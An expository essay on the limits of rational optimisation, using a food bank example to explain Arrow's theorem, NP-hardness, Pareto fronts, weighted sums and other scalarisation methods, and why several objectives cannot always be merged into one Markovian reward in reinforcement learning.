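# Limits of rational optimisation: several objectives, global optima and the aggregation of rankings

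## What a decision procedure must do, and what an impossibility theorem says

Optimisation means choosing the best available option by a stated standard. Airlines use it to set timetables, and developers use it to train most AI systems, adjusting a system until it scores as well as possible on some measure. Since the mid-twentieth century, economists and mathematicians have proved that optimisation cannot do several things people might naturally hope it could. The best known of these results, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, is that no method of merging people's rankings into a group ranking meets all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Other results concern the search for the best option, or standards that conflict.

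### From options to a choice

A food bank might use software to pick one delivery plan each week. Its staff would have to settle which plans are possible, score or rank them, decide what to do when one plan is better in one way and worse in another, search for the best, and combine people's views if several have a say. Any decision procedure involves versions of these steps, though a simple one may skip a few.

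The options are called *alternatives*, and this week they are plans A, B and C. An *objective* is a measure that the software uses to score the alternatives and that the food bank wants to maximise (or minimise, for something like fuel). The food bank has two objectives, the amount of food delivered and how evenly the plan shares it out. Higher is better on both.

| Plan | Food delivered | Evenness |
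|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 10 |

These scores give *cardinal information*, which shows the order of the alternatives and how far apart they are. On food, A scores 5 points more than B, and B scores 3 points more than C. A volunteer who writes only "A, then B, then C" gives *ordinal information*, which shows the order without the distances.

Plan A is best on food and plan C on evenness, so the two objectives conflict. An alternative is *Pareto-optimal* when no other is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three plans are Pareto-optimal. A fourth plan scoring (4, 5) would not be, because B shares the food just as evenly and delivers more of it. The staff could reject that plan without deciding how much evenness is worth, but they could not choose among A, B and C in the same way.

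The food bank can compare three plans by eye, but it must also route its vans, and the number of possible routes grows very quickly with the number of stops. Routing software often starts from one route and keeps making small changes that shorten it. It may end at a *local optimum*, such as a route that swapping any two stops would not shorten. A *global optimum* is at least as good as every alternative. Here it is a route that no other route beats, and it may be very different from the one the software found.

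Finally, a committee of three ranks the plans. The list of everyone's rankings is a *profile*, and an *aggregation rule* is a fixed method that turns every admissible profile into one collective ranking or choice. One such rule chooses the plan with the most first places and breaks ties alphabetically. The rule must cover every admissible profile because the committee adopts it before knowing how members will vote. Three plans can be ranked in 6 ways without ties, so three members can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. If members may also declare ties, each has 13 possible rankings, and the number of profiles rises to 2,197. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses this count to show how much Arrow demanded of a rule.

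### Three kinds of limit

Sometimes no method can meet every requirement. Arrow's theorem shows that with more than two alternatives, no rule for aggregating rankings meets all his conditions, however much computing power is available. A committee that wants a rule has to give up or weaken a condition.

Routing the vans is different because a shortest route exists, and a program that tried every route would find it, but this would take too long. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast exact method for any NP-hard problem. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that tens of thousands of problems either all have a fast method or all lack one. They include the travelling salesman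 problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open in December 2026, so this limit rests on an unproved assumption. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) said he was 96 per cent confident that there is no fast method. He had lowered his confidence from 97 to 95 per cent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how slow such problems must be, and raised it a point when the two companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Even a proof that no fast method exists would leave room for practical work. Fortnow notes that solvers may do well on the cases people care about, and in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) he treats a hardness result as a starting point for trying other approaches,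 whereas older textbooks treated it as a reason to give up. The food bank can settle for a good route or pay for more computing time.

The no-free-lunch theorem instead limits claims that one search method is better than another. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a method that does particularly well on one set of objective functions, which assign each alternative its score, must do correspondingly poorly on all the others. A vendor who tells the food bank that a routing program is simply the best has therefore left out which routing problems the program is good at.

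### Reading an impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, describes impossibility theorems as contradictions among stated goals. Such a theorem shows that conditions 1 to *n* cannot all hold together, so every procedure in use violates at least one of them. The first thing to read is therefore the list of conditions. The next step is to identify which condition the real problem breaks or does not need, and then what is lost without it.

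Voting theorists call these conditions axioms, which can mislead. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) point out in *What's in an axiom?* that a logician's axiom is something obviously true, whereas a voting theorist's is something obviously desirable. Arrow called his conditions value judgements. A committee can reject one without making a logical mistake, provided it is ready to defend the rejection.

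The no-free-lunch theorem is a good one to practise on because its conditions are exact. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, starts from a version in which all search methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of objective functions if and only if each function is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling any function's scores among the alternatives always gives another function in the set. For the vans, any shuffling of lengths among routes would have to give another routing problem the food bank might face. Real roads don't meet this condition, because two routes that differ in a single turn usually have similar lengths, and a search method can exploit the similarity. The paper also reports a proof that problem classes of practical relevance are unlikely to be closed under permutation.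 The theorem's premise therefore fails for the food bank, which leaves room for some methods to outperform others, but the staff still have to find one that suits the structure of their problem.

Arrow's conditions need more judgement. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, discuss the United States Forest Service's land-use planning in the Shoshone National Forest in the mid-1990s, around a proposed oil and gas lease. The stakeholders, including the oil company, local industries and government bodies, disagreed about which plan to adopt. Freeborn and colleagues argue that the agency could still choose fairly, despite what a naive reading of Arrow's theorem suggests, because the theorem rules out only one combination of conditions and the agency was free to change one of them. It could drop the condition that people might rank the plans in any order, because it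 had to prepare an environmental impact statement, and the legal framework for that document puts the plans in a natural order. They argue that majority comparisons then produce a winner if the number of voters is odd, and that the agency could count itself twice if the number was even.

This argument seems a little hasty, because an order among the plans is not enough to make majority voting work. The economist Duncan Black's result, which applies here, also requires each voter to have a favourite and to like plans less the further they lie from it on either side. Whether the oil company and its neighbours had such preferences is a question of fact. And an agency that votes twice has given up treating the participants equally, which some of them might mind more than losing one of Arrow's conditions.

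The condition to drop may also be one that nobody wrote down. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, divides impossibility results in physics into a goal, the physical assumptions, the mathematics that expresses them and the framework of the proof, and argues that a reader may question any of these parts. His main case is Coleman and Mandula's 1967 theorem that, under five listed conditions, the symmetries of space and time can be combined with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way. Much of the work on the problem then stopped. Within a few years, three groups who were not trying to get round the theorem had found a non-trivial combination, now called supersymmetry, using a more general kind of algebra than the theorem had tacitly assumed. Arrow's framework also tacitly restricts people to submitting rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if they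 submit grades such as "good" or "poor" instead, some rules meet reworded versions of all his conditions, although this depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by a grade.

Dardashti observes that a proof that one goal is impossible does not automatically rule out a weaker one. The food bank needs a single plan for the week, which is less than a complete collective ranking. Whether there is an acceptable way to choose that plan is a question for a separate theorem, not one about rankings. According to Freeborn and colleagues, the Forest Service wanted even less: a plan that stakeholders would not challenge, which required them to see the process as fair and transparent.

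Endriss and Schmidtlein measure part of what a committee gives up by imposing a condition. They define the strength of an axiom as the share of all conceivable rules that violate it. If a rule for the committee of three can answer each of the 216 profiles with one winning plan or several tied ones, there are 7 possible outcomes per profile and 7<sup>216</sup> conceivable rules, a number with 183 digits. The committee might require that a plan all three members put first wins outright. The members agree on a first choice in 24 profiles, and the requirement allows only one of the 7 outcomes in each, so only one rule in 7<sup>24</sup>, or about 190 billion billion, satisfies it. A ban on dictators, meaning members whose first choice always wins alone, excludes exactly three rules. By this measure, the unanimity requirement is far stronger than the ban, although it looks harmless. The measure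 counts absurd rules equally with sensible ones, so it cannot show which condition matters most to the people bound by it. It does show that dropping the ban on dictators would give the committee only three more rules to choose from, all of them dictatorships.

### When a problem can be stated as optimisation

A theorem about alternatives and scores applies to a real problem only once someone has expressed the problem in those terms. *Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) asks when this can be done. It defines optimisation as choosing an object *x* from a set *M* such that *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*m*) for every *m* in *M*, where *f* puts all the objects in a single order. Both *M* and *f* can be missing, and Carissimo and Korecki think they often are when people try to optimise a society or part of one.

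Carissimo and Korecki call the problem with *M* the object limit. The set is a model of the world, and the optimum is only as good as the model. The food bank's software may have the addresses and van sizes but no record that a church passes half its delivery on to a shelter. Social systems are open, meaning that influences from outside the model keep affecting them, and a larger computer does not supply what the model left out. When a program learns the model from data, part of this limit has been proved. Carissimo and Korecki cite 2017 work by Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, who showed that for some classes of functions a sample of scores does not contain enough information to optimise at all.

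The process limit arises when optimising changes the thing being optimised. In the paper's toy example, someone looks for the heaviest fish in an aquarium by lifting each one out and weighing it. Some fish thrash about and others defecate or eat from stress, which changes their weights. School-leaving exams show the same effect with more at stake. Students who know about the test study its format, pay for coaching or cheat, so the scores come to measure wealth as well as skill. Similarly, a food bank that uses the need each pantry reports to score how evenly it distributes food should expect pantries to report more need.

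These arguments rest on examples, and Carissimo and Korecki leave the question of how severe the limits are in a given system to future work. The alternatives they suggest, evolution and markets, have no fixed end point, so they are little help to a food bank that must load its vans on Monday. A rough model and a revisable score will be good enough for many practical purposes.

Their objective limit is harder to get around. Someone has to choose *f*, and optimisation cannot make that choice without a further objective, which someone would also have to choose. The problem arises even in the smallest example with two objectives. The definition requires that any two alternatives be comparable, but on the scores alone plan A is neither better nor worse than plan C. They write of such cases, "Choosing is a moral process, not a computational one." The food bank could set an exchange rate between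 food and evenness and leave the rest to the software, but it would then be making the choice when it set the rate.

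## Choosing a trade-off between several objectives

No exchange rate between food and evenness leads to plan B among the food bank's three plans, although a cautious committee might well prefer it. Some other methods lead to B, but they need different information from the staff and go wrong in different ways.

### The Pareto front

Two objectives share a maximum only if one alternative is best on both, and usually nothing ensures that one is. For a food bank, the plan that moves the most food sends full vans to a few large pantries, whereas a plan that shares food evenly spends hours on small ones. Akhter, Fährmann and colleagues (2024), in *Common Pitfalls to Avoid While Using Multiobjective Optimization in Machine Learning*, recommend checking first that the objectives conflict, because otherwise there is no trade-off to choose. Their test case was a neural network that had to fit measurements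 and obey a physical law, such as the equation for the spread of heat. The two aims barely conflicted when the measurements were exact, and conflicted more as the researchers added noise. In a harder problem about fluid flow, the conflict was worse with a small network than with a large one. Similarly, a food bank with only one van could face a conflict that a second van would ease.

Let *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), …, *f*<sub>m</sub>(*x*) be the scores of an alternative *x* on *m* objectives. Then *x* is Pareto-optimal if no alternative *y* has *f*<sub>i</sub>(*y*) ≥ *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) for every *i* and *f*<sub>j</sub>(*y*) > *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) for at least one *j*. The *Pareto front* is the set of scores of all Pareto-optimal alternatives. For the food bank, it consists of the points (10, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 10), with food first and evenness second.

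The front sometimes narrows the choice very little. Della Croce, Tsoukiàs and Moraïtis (2002), in *Why is difficult to make decisions under multiple criteria?*, point out that it may include every feasible option, as it does here.

### What weights can reach

A *weighted sum* multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the food bank puts weight *w* on food and 1 − *w* on evenness, the software maximises *w* × food + (1 − *w*) × evenness.

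When all the weights are positive, the winner is always Pareto-optimal. Suppose *x* has the highest weighted sum and some *y* is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Multiplying by positive weights preserves each comparison, so *y* has a higher weighted sum than *x*, a contradiction. The proof fails if a weight is zero. With all the weight on food, a plan scoring (10, 1) would tie with A, and the software might return it.

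The converse is false, because a Pareto-optimal alternative can lose for every choice of weights. On the food bank's numbers, A scores 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w* and C scores 2*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 8*w*. These scores always add up to 12, so the higher one is at least 6. B is Pareto-optimal but scores 5 for every weight, so it never wins.

On a graph with food on the horizontal axis and evenness on the vertical, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means moving that line outwards as far as it can go while still touching a plan. The segment from A to C passes through (6, 6), which lies further out than B, so whatever the weights, A or C is still ahead of the line when it reaches B. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) uses the standard name *supported* for points that maximise the weighted sum for some choice of weights,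 so B is unsupported.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives a condition under which the converse holds. Stated for maximisation, the condition is that for any two alternatives and any point on the segment between their scores, some alternative is at least as good as that point on every objective. The region on and below the front is then convex. The food bank fails the condition because it has no plan that scores at least 6 on both objectives. Convexity is sufficient but not necessary. If B scored (7, 7), the plans would still fail the condition, but any weight between 0.375 and 0.625 would pick B.

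On some Pareto fronts, no choice of weights selects a compromise. In an example by Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, someone wants to enclose a rectangle with as much area and as little fence as possible. The Pareto-optimal rectangles are the squares, of any size. With equal weights, a square of side *s* scores *s*² − 4*s*, its area minus its fence. This score falls until *s* = 2 and then rises without limit, so the best score belongs either to the largest square that fits on the land or to no enclosure at all. Other positive weights move the lowest point but still lead to one of these two choices. A program may land on an inward-curving stretch of front if it stops at a local optimum of the weighted sum, according to *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026), which concerns the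 layout of material in structures, but a designer can hardly plan on that.

A weighted sum also lets a gain on one objective offset any loss on another, a property that *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls fully compensatory. At equal weights, A's 8 extra points of food offset its 8 missing points of evenness compared with C, even if an evenness of 2 means that some pantries get almost nothing. To use weights well, the staff must know how much evenness they would give up for a point of food, and that rate must stay the same across the whole scale. Della Croce and colleagues add that preferences over some objectives must not depend on the level of the rest. They warn that forcing information into this form can produce a model that has nothing to do with the original problem.

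Even people who know their priorities may set the wrong weights. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, explains that a weight's effect depends on scales and units. Suppose a point of food stands for a tonne and someone starts recording food in units of 100 kilograms. The food scores become 100, 50 and 20, and the weight at which the software switches from C to A drops from 0.5 to about 0.09, although nobody's priorities have changed.

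A common remedy is to rescale each objective by its range. The *ideal point* collects the best score on each objective, here (10, 10), and the *nadir point* collects the worst scores among Pareto-optimal alternatives, here (2, 2). Dividing each score by the difference between these points on that objective removes the units. There are still no weights that select B, because stretching an axis leaves B on the same side of the line from A to C.

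### Thresholds, shortfalls and priorities

Other methods combine the same scores differently, and several of them choose B.

| Method | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights | 6 | 5 | 6 | A or C |
| Most food with evenness of at least 4 | fails | 5 | 2 | B |
| Smallest worst shortfall from (10, 10) | 8 | 5 | 8 | B |
| Largest product of the two scores | 20 | 25 | 20 | B |
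| Strict priority to food | 10 | 5 | 2 | A |
| Strict priority to evenness | 2 | 5 | 10 | C |

A threshold turns one objective into a minimum requirement. The staff set the lowest evenness they could accept, which may be easier to state than an exchange rate, and choose the plan that delivers the most food while meeting it. They can reach any Pareto-optimal plan, whatever the shape of the front, by setting the threshold at that plan's evenness. No other plan that meets this threshold can deliver more food, because it would also be at least as even, and the first plan would not be Pareto-optimal. This approach is also called the ε-constraint method, after the Greek letter for the threshold.

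A threshold can hide how much of the other objective is lost by meeting it. A plan scoring 9 for food and 3.9 for evenness would fail an evenness threshold of 4, and the food bank would choose B, giving up 4 points of food for 1.1 points of evenness. The staff would not learn of the plan they had missed unless someone tried a slightly lower threshold. If they required an evenness above 10, no plan would pass.

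*Chebyshev scalarisation* measures how far each plan falls short of the ideal point on each objective and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. A falls short by 0 on food and 8 on evenness, B by 5 on each, and C by 8 on food and 0 on evenness, so the method picks B. The staff can also weight the shortfalls. A weight on food above 8/13 gives A, one below 5/13 gives C, and one in between gives B. Emmerich and Deutz confirm that varying these weights reaches every point of a Pareto front, including those that weighted sums miss.

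To use this method, the staff must know what counts as ideal and how to compare a shortfall in food with one in evenness. The ideal point can mislead them if the software calculates it from the list of plans. Suppose someone adds a plan that nobody wants, which leaves all the food at one warehouse and scores (18, 0). The ideal point moves to (18, 10), and the worst shortfalls become 8 for A, 13 for B, 16 for C and 10 for the new plan, so the choice switches from B to A. The staff can prevent this by setting the reference point themselves.

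When plans tie, both thresholds and Chebyshev scalarisation can select one that is not Pareto-optimal. A fourth plan that scored (5, 7) would deliver as much food as B and share it more evenly, so B would no longer be Pareto-optimal. But both plans would pass the threshold with 5 points of food, and both would have a worst shortfall of 5 from (10, 10), so a program that broke ties at random could return B. According to Emmerich and Deutz, the usual repair for the Chebyshev method is to add a very small multiple of the sum of the objectives, so that the better plan wins the tie. With a threshold, the program can compare tied plans on evenness.

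Goal programming is one of the oldest and most widely used approaches. The decision-maker sets a target for each objective and minimises the total shortfall. With targets of 6 and 6, A and C each miss by 4 points in total and B misses by 2, so the food bank chooses B. With targets of 10 and 10, A and C each miss by 8 and B misses by 10. No plan exceeds these targets, so adding up the shortfalls gives the same ranking as a weighted sum with equal weights. Targets can also be too low. B fully meets targets of 4 and 4, so the program would not rank a plan scoring (6, 6) above B.

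Multiplying the scores favours balance because a low score on either objective pulls down the product. To use this method, the staff must know where zero lies on each scale. If they added 10 points to every score, the gaps between the plans' scores would stay the same, but the products would be 240 for A and C and only 225 for B.

Strict priority needs the least information, because it only requires knowing which objective matters more. The software maximises that objective and uses the other one to break ties. Bachtler proves that every alternative found this way can also be found with some weighted sum, so strict priority cannot reach B either. Exact ties are rare in measured quantities, so the second objective may never affect the choice. With food first, a plan scoring (10.1, 0) would beat A.

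Priorities and thresholds can also make the search harder. Della Croce and colleagues give an example with a single machine that processes jobs one at a time. It is easy to find an order that minimises the weighted total of completion times, or one that minimises the worst delay past a due date. Finding the order with the lowest weighted total among those that minimise the worst delay is NP-hard, because keeping the worst delay at its minimum gives every job a deadline. A weighted sum of the two objectives adds no such constraint. If the food bank wants to save both minutes and fuel on the way to a single pantry, it can weight the two, add them up for each road and run an ordinary shortest-route program on the totals.

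### Tossing a coin between plans

Weights have a stronger defence than convenience. If the food bank tosses a coin each week to choose between A and C, it averages 6 points of food and an evenness of 6, which beats B on both objectives. On this view, the weighted sum correctly rejects B, and the mistake is to consider only one plan at a time.

The argument holds beyond this example. Bachtler notes that the best achievable weighted sum is the same whether one chooses only among single alternatives or also among mixtures of them. With a finite list, no positive weights select a given Pareto-optimal alternative exactly when some mixture of the others does better on average. Once mixtures count as options, the region below the front becomes convex and weights can reach the whole front. But the weights still don't settle the choice. At *w* = 0.5, A, C and every mixture of the two have the same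 weighted sum of 6, so someone has to decide how often to use each plan.

Each week is still lopsided, with an evenness of 2 or a food score of 2. How much this matters depends on whether a good week can make up for a bad one. Pantries can store tins, so for those that receive them a steady average may be all that counts, but last week's fresh milk doesn't help a family this week. If the food bank needs an evenness of 4 every week, it must choose B and deliver 5 points of food. If it only needs to average 4 over a month, three weeks of A and one of C deliver an average of 8.

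The mean of four weekly evenness scores can differ from the evenness of the month's total deliveries. The month could be more even than any of its weeks if plan A favoured different pantries each time, but if it always favoured the same ones, the others would repeatedly go short. The economist John Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums also relies on averages over chance outcomes, and it raises the same question about the people for whom chance turns out badly.

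### Showing the whole front

The staff could look at the whole Pareto front and choose the plan they prefer, without fixing weights or thresholds in advance. This works for three plans, but the number of Pareto-optimal alternatives can double with every added item or junction.

Röglin (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization*, gives an example in which someone chooses which of *n* items to pack and wants high value and low weight. Item *i* has value 2<sup>*i*</sup> and weight 2<sup>*i*</sup>. No two selections weigh the same, and the heavier of any two is always more valuable, so all 2<sup>*n*</sup> selections are Pareto-optimal. With 20 items, there are more than a million such selections.

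Pierre Hansen showed in 1980 that a network can also have exponentially many Pareto-optimal routes. *A Multi-objective Perspective on the Cable-Trench Problem* (2023) summarises his idea as choosing the costs so that exponentially many routes each land on a different point of the front. In one such network, a van passes through a series of junctions numbered from 0. At junction *k* the driver can take a free road that adds 2<sup>*k*</sup> minutes or a toll road that adds 2<sup>*k*</sup> euros. After three junctions there are eight possible routes, each with a different number of minutes from 0 to 7. The minutes and euros always add up to 7, so a faster route is always more expensive and all eight are Pareto-optimal. With 30 junctions there are more than a billion such routes. Weighting minutes against euros can't single out a route between the two extremes, because equal weights make every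 route tie and any other weights pick the all-toll or the all-free route.

Röglin reports that in applications the number of Pareto-optimal solutions usually grows only moderately. He explains the difference with smoothed analysis, which takes the worst possible problem and changes its numbers slightly at random. For a large class of problems, the expected number of Pareto-optimal solutions then grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The examples above depend on exact powers of two, a pattern that real tolls and travel times seldom follow.

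If the front is still too long, a good sample may be enough. In *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) define an approximate front by a tolerance ε. For every alternative, the sample must contain one that is at least as good on every objective once its scores are multiplied by 1 + ε. They prove that a small sample always exists under very general conditions. To do so, they divide each scale into bands whose upper end is 1 + ε times the lower end, then keep one Pareto-optimal alternative from each occupied cell of the resulting grid. Because the bands grow in proportion, even a very long scale needs few of them. If food scores run from 1 to 1,000 and the tolerance is 10 per cent, 73 bands cover the scale. With only two objectives, the food bank can keep the most even plan in each food band, so 73 plans are enough even if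 the exact front contains millions. But the size of the sample grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

Such a sample may exist but still be hard to find. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that a program can build one quickly if and only if it can quickly solve a simpler task. Given a target for each objective, the program must either return an alternative that meets all the targets or correctly report that none exceeds them all by a factor of 1 + ε. Hansen had already found a fast approximation method for shortest paths with two criteria, so the billion toll routes are manageable. Unless P = NP, no such method exists for finding the cheapest way to cut a network in two under two cost measures. When any mixture of two solutions counts as a solution and the objectives are linear, approximating the front is essentially no harder than approximating the best solution for a single objective.

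Interactive methods also avoid the long list, by showing a few options and letting the user say what to improve. In NIMBUS, the user looks at one solution and marks which objectives should get better and which may get worse. Ceyhan's ParetoChat uses a language model to turn ordinary requests into settings for such methods. In simulations it needed fewer candidate solutions than established interactive methods, but the quality of its solutions was less consistent, and with real courier data it sometimes misinterpreted a request. Ceyhan also notes that users can reach only the solutions that the underlying methods can find. For example, a system that uses only weighted sums cannot produce plan B, whatever the user requests.

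Any displayed front also depends on estimated scores. In *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, Súkeník and Lampert (2022) study models whose scores come from a data sample. They prove that every truly Pareto-optimal model has a close match among those that look Pareto-optimal on the sample, but that some models that look Pareto-optimal may be far from it. Suppose a plan's true scores are (9.9, 0) and the staff estimate its food score at 10.1. The plan then appears to deliver the most food and is placed on the front, although A actually delivers slightly more food and does much better on the other objective.

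### Signs of a bad choice

The clearest warning is a solution that jumps between extremes when a weight changes slightly. At a weight of 0.49 on food the software picks C, and at 0.51 it picks A, so the food delivered goes from 2 to 10. Some jumping is normal, since Bachtler shows that each alternative a weighted sum can find is chosen across one connected range of weights, so on a finite list the choice must change in steps. But a large step should make the staff suspect a hidden compromise, which they can look for by setting a threshold inside the gap. Here, requiring an evenness of at least 4 finds B. Trying more weights would not have found it, a limitation engineers have known about since at least 1997, when Das and Dennis published *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*.

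People's reactions to the options are also evidence about their weights. A committee member who prefers B to A must have a weight below 0.375 on food, and one who prefers B to C must have a weight above 0.625. Someone can consistently hold both preferences, but no single exchange rate between the objectives fits them, so a program that keeps adjusting weights to match the answers will never converge.

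A chart of the front can also mislead. Akhter and colleagues criticise an earlier study that reported inward-curving stretches on fronts it had computed with weighted sums, which generally cannot find such stretches. They think the study's logarithmic axes distorted the shape, and they advise judging it on linear axes. They also recommend comparing all the results with one another and deleting any that another result beats. If the software keeps returning plans that are beaten by others, the staff should check for a zero weight, an unbroken tie or a search that stopped too early.

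## Putting several objectives into one reward function

Software that sends out a delivery van every morning makes a long series of decisions. Developers often train such software by *reinforcement learning*. The program observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The aim is to find the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

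The reward is normally *Markovian*, which means that it depends only on the present state and action, as with a point for every delivery to the north of town. A point for going north right after a trip south is Markovian only if the state records the last trip. Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis* that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If he is right, a food bank with two objectives can always merge them into one reward before training starts.

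### When one reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals the hypothesis covers. They describe a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Four of their five conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the ranking compares any two lotteries, though it may call them equal.
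- Transitivity: the ranking contains no cycles.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

These four axioms guarantee that each history can be assigned a utility *u* such that a better lottery always has a higher expected utility. A developer could then set the program's reward after every step to the change in utility. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so it need not be Markovian.

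The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes the dependence on the past. It requires that putting the same step *t* in front of two histories always shrinks the difference between them by the same factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1:

*u*(*t* then *A*) − *u*(*t* then *B*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)]

If *B* is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the equation becomes *u*(*t* then *A*) = *u*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*A*). The reward for a step is then the utility of that step on its own, and the utility of a longer history is the discounted sum of its rewards. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so a goal can be expressed as a Markovian reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, if and only if it meets all five conditions.

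Some ordinary goals violate independence. Suppose the food bank wants to deliver as much food as possible on average, provided that evenness averages at least 4. Plan B, with an evenness of 5, meets the requirement and plan A, with 2, does not, so B ranks higher. If each plan is mixed half and half with plan C, the mixture of A and C averages 6 for food and 6 for evenness, and the mixture of B and C averages 3.5 and 7.5. Both mixtures meet the requirement, and the one with A delivers more food, so it now ranks higher, which independence rules out. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and conclude that constrained goals do not always count as goals in their sense. A food bank with a duty to meet an average standard might reply that its goal is clear enough and that independence is too strict a requirement.

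### The smaller of two totals

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single Markovian reward can express a combination of several rewards only if that combination is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Two objectives are equivalent here if they rank all policies the same way.

They illustrate the limit with a program that has two actions, each of which earns a point on a different reward, and that aims to make the smaller total as large as possible. For the food bank, the actions could be sending the van north or south, with a point to the district that gets the delivery. Suppose a single reward pays *a* for going north and *b* for going south. Over two days, without discounting, the possibilities are:

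| Trips | North's total | South's total | Smaller total | Single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North twice | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2*a* |
| One each | 1 | 1 | 1 | *a* + *b* |
| South twice | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2*b* |

The food bank wants one trip to each district to rank above two trips to either one. But *a* + *b* is halfway between 2*a* and 2*b*, so it can never exceed both. If *a* and *b* are equal, all three options tie. Otherwise, the highest-ranked option sends both trips to the district with the larger value.

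Skalse and Abate attribute the failure to memory. The best trip today may depend on which district has received more so far, but every Markovian reward has an optimal policy that uses no memory. Memory seems to be only part of the explanation. A dispatcher who chooses the district by tossing a coin every morning uses no memory, yet gives both districts the same expected total. A single reward still cannot rank this policy above both of the policies that always serve the same district, because it values the coin toss at the average of the two.

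The proof shows that the limit arises because a reward function scores policies by their average total reward. Any policy can be described by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. The expected total of any reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so it is a linear function of the list. Two policies with the same expected totals on all the original rewards must tie under the combined goal, and so under any single reward that expresses it. Skalse and Abate show that the achievable lists fill enough of the space around them for this property to extend to the whole space. A linear function that stays the same whenever several others do must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

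Thresholds and strict priorities fail the same test, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. Most of the methods that selected plan B therefore have no equivalent in a single Markovian reward. The same is true of some forms of caution. Someone may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and economists model this by making each extra point worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no second Markovian reward can adjust the totals of all possible histories in this way.

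These results concern the ranking of all policies. If only the best policy matters, a reward can single out any fixed policy that uses no memory or chance by giving 1 point for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate reject this weaker standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. Designing such a reward also requires the developer to already know what the program should do. For small, fully known environments, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) provides efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and construct one if it does.

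The food bank can also avoid the limit by including both running totals in the state. The program can then earn a point whenever the smaller total rises, so a first trip north earns nothing and a trip south the next day earns 1, as the food bank wants. However, this makes the learning problem larger, with 496 possible pairs of totals over a 30-day month with one delivery a day. Skalse and Abate suggest instead adjusting the policy directly to raise a smooth approximation of the smaller total, without first reducing the goal to one reward.

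### Objectives that discount the future differently

Even a plain sum of two objectives can fail if one of them looks further ahead. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, since its pleasure matters mostly today. A day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives these values:

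| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work | 3.18 |

Today, the person would rather work tomorrow than play again, by 3.20 to 3.18. But when tomorrow comes, playing for one more day is again worth 3.20, while starting work immediately is worth 3.00. Someone who recalculates every morning therefore plays for ever and gets 1.00, the worst of the four plans.

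Pitis proves more generally that no combined preference meets all of the following requirements. Each objective and the combined preference must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must match tomorrow's preferences, which rules out the reversal above. If every objective is indifferent between two plans, the combined preference must be too. The method must also work for any discount factors and give every objective some influence.

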